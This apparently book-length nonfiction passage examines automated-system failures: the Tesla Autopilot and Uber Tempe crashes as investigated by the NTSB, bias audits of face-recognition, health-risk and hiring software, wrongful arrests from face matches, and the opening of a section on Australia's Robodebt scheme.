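Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in September 2016. At higher speeds, the first warning now came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, down from up to five. A driver who triggered repeated alerts could not use Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it still monitored their hands rather than their eyes.

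Huang was driving to work on US Highway 101, the type of road for which Tesla recommended Autopilot, so restricting the software by road type would probably not have saved him. Tesla did warn drivers about faded lane markings, and a line at the site was faded. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's records. Autosteer turned the car left out of its lane 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the end of a concrete barrier, as the car was entering the triangle of pavement between the main lanes and an exit.

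Two seconds later the software stopped detecting the vehicle it had been following, so it began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that Huang had set. The car hit the barrier's protective cushion at 71 mph. The collision warning and emergency brakes did not activate, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of object. The sensor registered no hands on the wheel during those six seconds, and Huang neither braked nor steered away.

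The warnings to keep hands on the wheel could not have helped after the Autosteer error. If a driver ignored the first visual warning, the car waited 15 seconds before making a sound. At 65 mph it would travel about 435 metres in that time, more than twice the distance from where the error occurred to the barrier.

The NTSB concluded that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him, and that Autopilot's ineffective monitoring of the driver had made this easier. It also found that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the cushion, which another crash had damaged 11 days earlier.

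In 2017 the NTSB asked manufacturers to confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to measure drivers' attention. In March 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of another truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner. The crash's similarity to the one that killed Brown suggests that the new warnings had not fixed the main problem. By 2020 the NTSB rated Tesla's response to both recommendations unacceptable. It also criticised NHTSA for waiting for problems to occur.

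### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its test car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk.

After detecting an object, the software classified it and gave it a likely goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. The software then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay still. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the following sequence.

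| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
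| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Stationary; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel, switching off the software |

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout. Her successive positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. But each time the classification changed, the software had to estimate her path again from a single position, which shows neither speed nor direction. Whenever it kept the same classification long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

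The software also did not predict by default that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber's staff knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

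### Why the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could avoid a collision only by exceeding its braking limits. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency that required exceeding these limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began.

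After the pause, the car would brake up to the limits if this could still prevent a crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe it reached that stage 0.2 seconds before impact. It is unclear from the records whether the slowdown had begun when the operator turned the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had been travelling at almost 45 mph a few seconds earlier, but was already slowing for a planned right turn.

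Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms. A car that brakes violently for an imaginary obstacle can injure its occupants or cause a crash behind it. Uber therefore accepted that the software would miss more real dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to catch them. The NTSB thought that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with software that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

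The one-second pause explains only part of the failure. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. By a rough calculation, even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph under Uber's limits on braking. If the braking had been able to build up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. If the software had correctly predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time within the original limits.

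### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, according to the NTSB's *Collision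 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the operator using a phone.

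A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore knew that some operators broke the rule, but its checks were too few and too selective to show how common this was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in Tempe before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

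The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, despite having no background in safety management. The NTSB described this as an inadequate safety culture. The engineers' design depended on attentive operators, but nobody was assigned to check whether they were paying attention.

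### Testing without prior review

No government agency had to approve Uber's tests in Arizona. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although California alone had issued test permits to 62 developers. Uber submitted its first assessment after the crash.

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. On 1 March 2018 he signed an order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars carried an operator.

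A reviewer probably would not have discovered that the software discarded an object's earlier positions, but could more easily have asked how Uber kept a lone operator attentive and what would happen if she looked away. The NTSB recommended that Arizona ask developers such questions and have experts assess the answers before testing began. Arizona had not done so by November 2019.

The crash influenced guidance that Pennsylvania had issued in July 2018. The guidance called for a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph. Participation was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had compared the safety effects of different states' rules.

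### What Herzberg and the operator did

Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did without giving way. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to a crosswalk about 115 metres north, although the median also had brick paving that looked like a path. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The NTSB thought the drug might have impaired her perception or judgment, and listed her crossing as a contributing factor. It also considered such crossings a risk that anyone testing cars in a city should expect.

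The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving. Herzberg became visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but the video made the road look darker than it was. When police repeated the approach at night, an officer in the car could see a pedestrian in similar clothes from 194 metres away. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

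The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked at the lower part of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and was looking at work messages on another phone.

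The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause of the crash was the Uber safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and weak safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. Its findings do not assign legal blame.

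### Who was held responsible

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County prosecutor reviewing the case against Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

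Vasquez broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death, which is one defense of this outcome. Criminal law also has difficulty with harm that results from many people's decisions. But she was the only person convicted, and she had no control over the decisions Uber's managers and engineers made. The managers had removed the second operator and rarely checked on her, and the engineers had made the car depend on her in exactly this kind of emergency.

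In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA concluded that the controls on Autopilot's Autosteer feature might not prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks, close to what the NTSB had requested six years earlier. In April 2024 NHTSA said that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

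Huang's family settled its lawsuit against Tesla that month for an undisclosed sum. Juries in two earlier California trials over Autopilot had found in Tesla's favour. A federal jury in Miami found against Tesla on 1 August 2025, in a case about the death of Naibel Benavides Leon.

In April 2019, a Tesla drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

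Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

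Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, leaving the company to take its case to the federal appeals court. The jury's verdict does not bind other juries, but the jurors rejected the argument that a driver's obvious negligence clears the manufacturer of all responsibility.

### Whether a person can supervise the software

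Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to notice what the software missed. The NTSB reviewed earlier research on such supervision and concluded that people are "very poor at this task". Researchers had found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The Patriot crews of 2003 had faced a similar problem when they supervised a system they had learned to trust.

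Operators of test cars may become less attentive as the software improves, because complacency grows with reliability. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. Even if every trip covered the full route, the fleet's trips totalled only about 560,000 miles. American drivers averaged roughly one death in 90 million miles at the time, so an uneventful record on that route was almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal crash, though it may have reassured the operators.

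Supervision also requires a person to notice a problem before an alarm sounds. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's software audibly warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That response would have been fast enough if an alarm had sounded when the sensors first detected Herzberg, but too slow if it had sounded when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. One response cannot establish a typical reaction time, but it shows that she could respond to an alarm even though she was not reliably watching the road.

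The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but it also called an earlier 26-second look away from the road deliberate. Dismissing careless employees helps if the problem is misconduct but does much less if the job makes most people inattentive. The behaviour of Brown, Huang and the 18 operators whom Uber caught suggests that the problem was wider than one person. However, people also use phones while driving ordinary cars, and crash investigations alone cannot show how much the automation increased the habit, which requires comparing drivers' behaviour with and without the software. When the NTSB reported on Brown's death, Virginia Tech and Volvo were collecting data on how people used such systems.

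Some manufacturers began using cameras to monitor drivers. Cadillac's Super Cruise, introduced in the 2018 CT6, tracked the position of the driver's head with an infrared camera. This measures attention more directly than force on the steering wheel does, though a person can face the road while thinking about something else. European regulators set time limits. A United Nations rule adopted in 2017 required lane-keeping systems to warn a driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, which is longer than the whole sequence that killed Huang, and to switch off after a minute.

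Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions, accounted for some pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer suppressed braking. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a revised version, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

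That simulation was a limited test, because Uber's engineers already knew which failure to correct. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second pause, but it initially tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs from 44 mph, so both the software and its supervisors had an easier task than in Tempe. Uber expected to finish introducing its new safety-management system by 2024, but it sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor, in December 2020.

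## Tests that found bias in face recognition, hiring and health care, 2015 to 2020

ProPublica could test COMPAS because its reporters obtained the scores and the records of later arrests under Florida's open-records law. Outsiders rarely had such data about commercial software. In 2015 most of what the public knew about bias in these products came from individual complaints, which can show that a system failed once but not how often it fails or for whom. Over the next five years researchers began to measure error rates, for example by running their own photographs through commercial products.

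### Google Photos and Amazon's hiring tool

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, posted a screenshot showing that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, in an album labelled "Gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, but nobody outside the company learned how common the mistake was or what caused it. In 2018 *Wired* magazine ran more than 40,000 animal pictures through the service and got no results for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked the gorilla label. The block prevented the insult but also stopped users from finding pictures of gorillas, and it was not evidence that the software had become better at recognising Black people.

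Much less is certain about Amazon's experimental hiring tool. Reuters reported on it in October 2018, citing five unnamed people. They said that in 2014 engineers began building software that gave applicants one to five stars, and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the engineers had noticed that it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They changed the software to treat those terms as neutral but could not rule out that it would find other signs of an applicant's sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

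Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The explanation for the bias is plausible, since a model that learns from past applicants will also learn past preferences. But Amazon published neither the model nor any error rates, so the size of the bias is unknown.

### "Gender Shades" and the repeat audit

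In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured error rates, which the earlier stories lacked. They tested three products that classify the person in a photograph as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii.

Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal much about how systems performed on them. IJB-A, which the American government had designed to be geographically diverse, included 22 among its 500 public figures, or 4.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colour and their high share of women members. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types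 into one group and the three darker types into another.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper describes these figures as one minus the predictive value, but they appear to be the share of each group that the software mislabelled, because for Microsoft and IBM their average, weighted by group size, gives the overall error rate.

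A company could have advertised accuracy of 88% to 94% without mentioning that its product was wrong about one in three or one in five darker-skinned women. Testing only by sex or only by skin type would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ was most accurate for darker-skinned men, so almost all of its errors on darker-skinned people involved women.

The European portraits were sharper than some of the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members varied in skin colour. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This suggests that image quality was not the only cause, though the comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The usual explanation for the gap is that the companies trained their software mainly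 on lighter faces, but none of them had disclosed its training data. The researchers noted that hairstyles, face shapes and other features that vary with skin colour could also have contributed.

IBM and Microsoft responded by announcing improvements. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on photographs it had gathered itself. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and cut errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20.

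Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM, though IBM's rate was almost five times the figure from its own test. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's product misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified about 23%. Neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men. The three companies named in the first audit now had lower error rates for darker-skinned women than these two, which suggests that publicity helped. The evidence that it did is weak, because the researchers did not choose the companies at random and had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos.

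Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, and that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product. The first point was correct, because a product could be poor at guessing sex but good at identifying people, which is what police use face recognition for.

### False matches and missed matches

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested identification directly. It ran nearly 200 algorithms submitted by vendors on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people, drawn from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Some algorithms did one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Others did one-to-many matching, which searches a database for one face.

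*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported that the rate of false positives (matches between two different people) often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives (missed matches) usually differed by a factor of less than three. In one-to-one matching, false positives were most common for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which supports the idea that training data matter.

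The harm from an error depends on what the software is used for. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but if it accepts a stranger, the stranger can read the owner's messages. In a police search, a missed match may let an offender go, and a false match may make an innocent person a suspect. The one-to-many test used 1.6 million American mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. Price (2019) noted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that not every algorithm had this problem and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

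*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, emphasised the best performers, noting that the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. This is compatible with NIST's finding that most algorithms did show differences. The results for the best algorithms prove that large gaps are avoidable, which the fairness theorems alone could not establish. But people may still face such gaps if their local police have bought a different product or have not updated an old one.

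### Health spending as a proxy for illness

The tests of face recognition checked whether the software's answers about each photograph were correct. In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a commercial risk score that accurately predicted the wrong thing. A large American teaching hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave them more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

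The software used one year of a patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider them. Cost was a convenient proxy for need because insurers already record it for everyone and very sick people usually cost a lot to treat.

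Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, so they could compare the software's predictions, the patients' later medical costs and how ill the patients were.

Predicted cost matched actual cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only the software's stated task would have passed it. But when the researchers compared patients with the same score, they found that the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients' diabetes and hypertension were less well controlled.

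The score was a forecast of spending, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggested that Black patients had more trouble getting to care, and that doctors treated them differently or had given them reason for distrust. Whatever the cause, an accurate forecast of spending gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

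This can happen even when the forecast has no errors. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to spending on a white patient and $1,600 to spending on a Black patient. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of $8,000 or more will admit white patients who have four conditions, but Black patients only once they have five.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that 17.7% of the patients selected automatically were Black, and that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal priority. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker, which press reports identified as Optum, confirmed the original pattern in its own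 records of about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured disparity by 84%. This test used past records, so it could not show whether Black patients would receive more care.

Optum replied that cost was only one of several things its customers should consider, along with doctors' judgment. The reply has some merit, since an insurer that wants to reduce its bills may want to predict them, but the hospital was using the prediction to decide who needed help. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. Doctors can record an illness only in patients they see, so the count may still understate illness among people who get less care. The sickest patients are also not always the ones extra nursing would help most.

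COMPAS had a similar weakness, but nobody in Broward County had an independent record of crimes to compare with the arrests. The hospital had blood tests, so researchers could measure how much the proxy differed from what it was meant to represent.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on his lawn in front of his wife and daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had linked a poor image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft in person, then picked Williams's picture from a set of six. Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. He spent 30 hours in a detention centre, according to TechYes, and the police department later admitted to "sloppy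 investigative work".

His case was the first publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States, and it shows how a weak match can look like strong evidence. A search compares the suspect's photograph with a whole database, and Florida police, for example, share one of about 40 million photographs. If software wrongly matched only one in a million pairs of strangers, a search of that database would return about 40 wrong photographs, and if the offender was not in the database, every result would be wrong. The software ranks the results by resemblance, so an innocent person at the top of the list is likely to look much like the offender. A witness who then picks that person from a line-up confirms only that the two look alike.

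Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to change its policy. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes the rule as requiring independent evidence for a warrant. The city also agreed to review its earlier cases.

Few other American police forces have such a binding rule. In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland counted Kimberlee Williams (no relation) as the fourteenth person publicly known to have had such an arrest. She lived in Oklahoma, said she had never been to Maryland, and spent six months in jail on a Maryland warrant. By September the number was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee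 grandmother*.

The real number is probably higher than the sixteen known cases. Defendants often do not learn that police used the software, and an ACLU lawyer says some officers avoid writing it down. Most of the known victims are Black, as the test results would suggest, though StateScoop reports that one, Kimberlee Williams, is white. Sixteen cases are too few to separate the effect of the software's errors from the effects of whom police search for and whose mugshots they hold.

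In 2025 two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota saw the same face recognition match between a fraudster's fake identity card and Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match, while Fargo's police obtained a warrant. She spent more than five months in custody.

Courts have begun to set the same limit that Detroit accepted. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective immunity at that stage.

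### Newer tests and the choice of threshold in Britain

British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software they use for these searches, made by the German company Cognitec, on photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. With no minimum similarity score set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database. Problems appeared in searches for people who were not in it.

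| | False match at a threshold of 0.8 | Right person found at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the 0.8 threshold, Black women's photographs produced a false match in 9.9% of searches and Black men's in 0.4%. At 0.9, the software made no false matches. The figures for Asian people suggest that the software generally gives them higher similarity scores, so a single threshold is more lenient for them. Black people had more false matches at 0.8 and fewer correct ones at 0.9, which suggests that the software is worse at telling them apart. The 9.9% comes from only 60 women, but the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

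Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, when an earlier review by the laboratory found it. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had complained of losing leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, the 0.9 threshold lost only about 8% of correct matches, but the photographs there were good, and more would be lost with blurred security footage. The Home Office, the interior ministry, would not say what threshold the police were using.

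The Information Commissioner's Office, the national data-protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The version in use was several updates old, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the policing inspectorate has since found that police were still using software they knew to be biased, and that some officers treated its scores as entirely accurate.

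The Home Office has bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that the new software has settings with high accuracy and no significant difference between groups. Whether it fixes the problem will depend on police keeping to those settings, since the old software also had a threshold at which its false matches disappeared.

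Results for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, look better. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the London police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, or 99.5%, were correct. It puts the false positive rate at 0.0003% of all faces scanned. Police in Western Australia reported a rate of 0.0009% from a trial in 2026. But eight of their 209 alerts, or nearly 4%, were wrong, and this error rate is more useful to someone an officer has just stopped.

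Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a recent arrest in Florida that better matching would not have prevented. A sex offender had used another man's Facebook photographs on a dating app, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran them through a database that uses Idemia's algorithms. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and deputies arrested him for the offender's crime.

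### Hiring software and *Mobley v. Workday*

Outsiders know much less about commercial hiring software, because only the vendor and the employer see the scores. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

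Researchers have instead tested the general-purpose language models that employers can use to read résumés. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women slightly higher scores than equally qualified men and gave Black men lower ones, differences that would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps, of up to 12%, when they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture, with the models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The direction of bias therefore depends on the model and the wording, and neither study shows whether a particular employer's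 system is biased.

A lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use, may produce such a test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and being rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. European law classes hiring software as high-risk, but Mobley had to rely on older American laws against discrimination.

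The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept his disparate impact claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, regardless of intent. In 2024 Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it doesn't hire anyone for them. In June 2026 she let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses proxies such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

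The main dispute now is whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed collectively in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates.

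Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé's skills with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits, and the third looks for past applicants to suggest. Workday says two companies built them on different data and that each employer configures them separately. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday also says there is no proof that the tools assessed most of the applications at issue.

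This argument is hard to reconcile with Workday's public assurance that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If the tools behave so differently at each employer that no common answer exists, a vendor's general test cannot show that they are harmless at any particular employer. But the plaintiffs still have to show a disparity, and hundreds of rejections do not show one without the results of other applicants for the same jobs. No court has yet ruled whether Workday's software is biased. Lin will hear arguments on the wider classes in March 2027.

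## Automated fraud and debt decisions in welfare, 2013 to 2025

Derek Mobley has to prove that Workday's software treated him unfairly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government used a simple calculation to allege that it had overpaid people, and they had to show that it was wrong. Agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands also relied on software to identify suspected fraud. They could stop payments that families lived on and demand money that families had already spent.

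### Robodebt's arithmetic

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings themselves, while the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the two. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the department spread the tax-office income evenly over a period, treated the result as the person's fortnightly income, and looked for fortnights in which the person had reported less.

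It then asked the recipient to explain the difference. If the recipient did not send enough information, the department charged a debt and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

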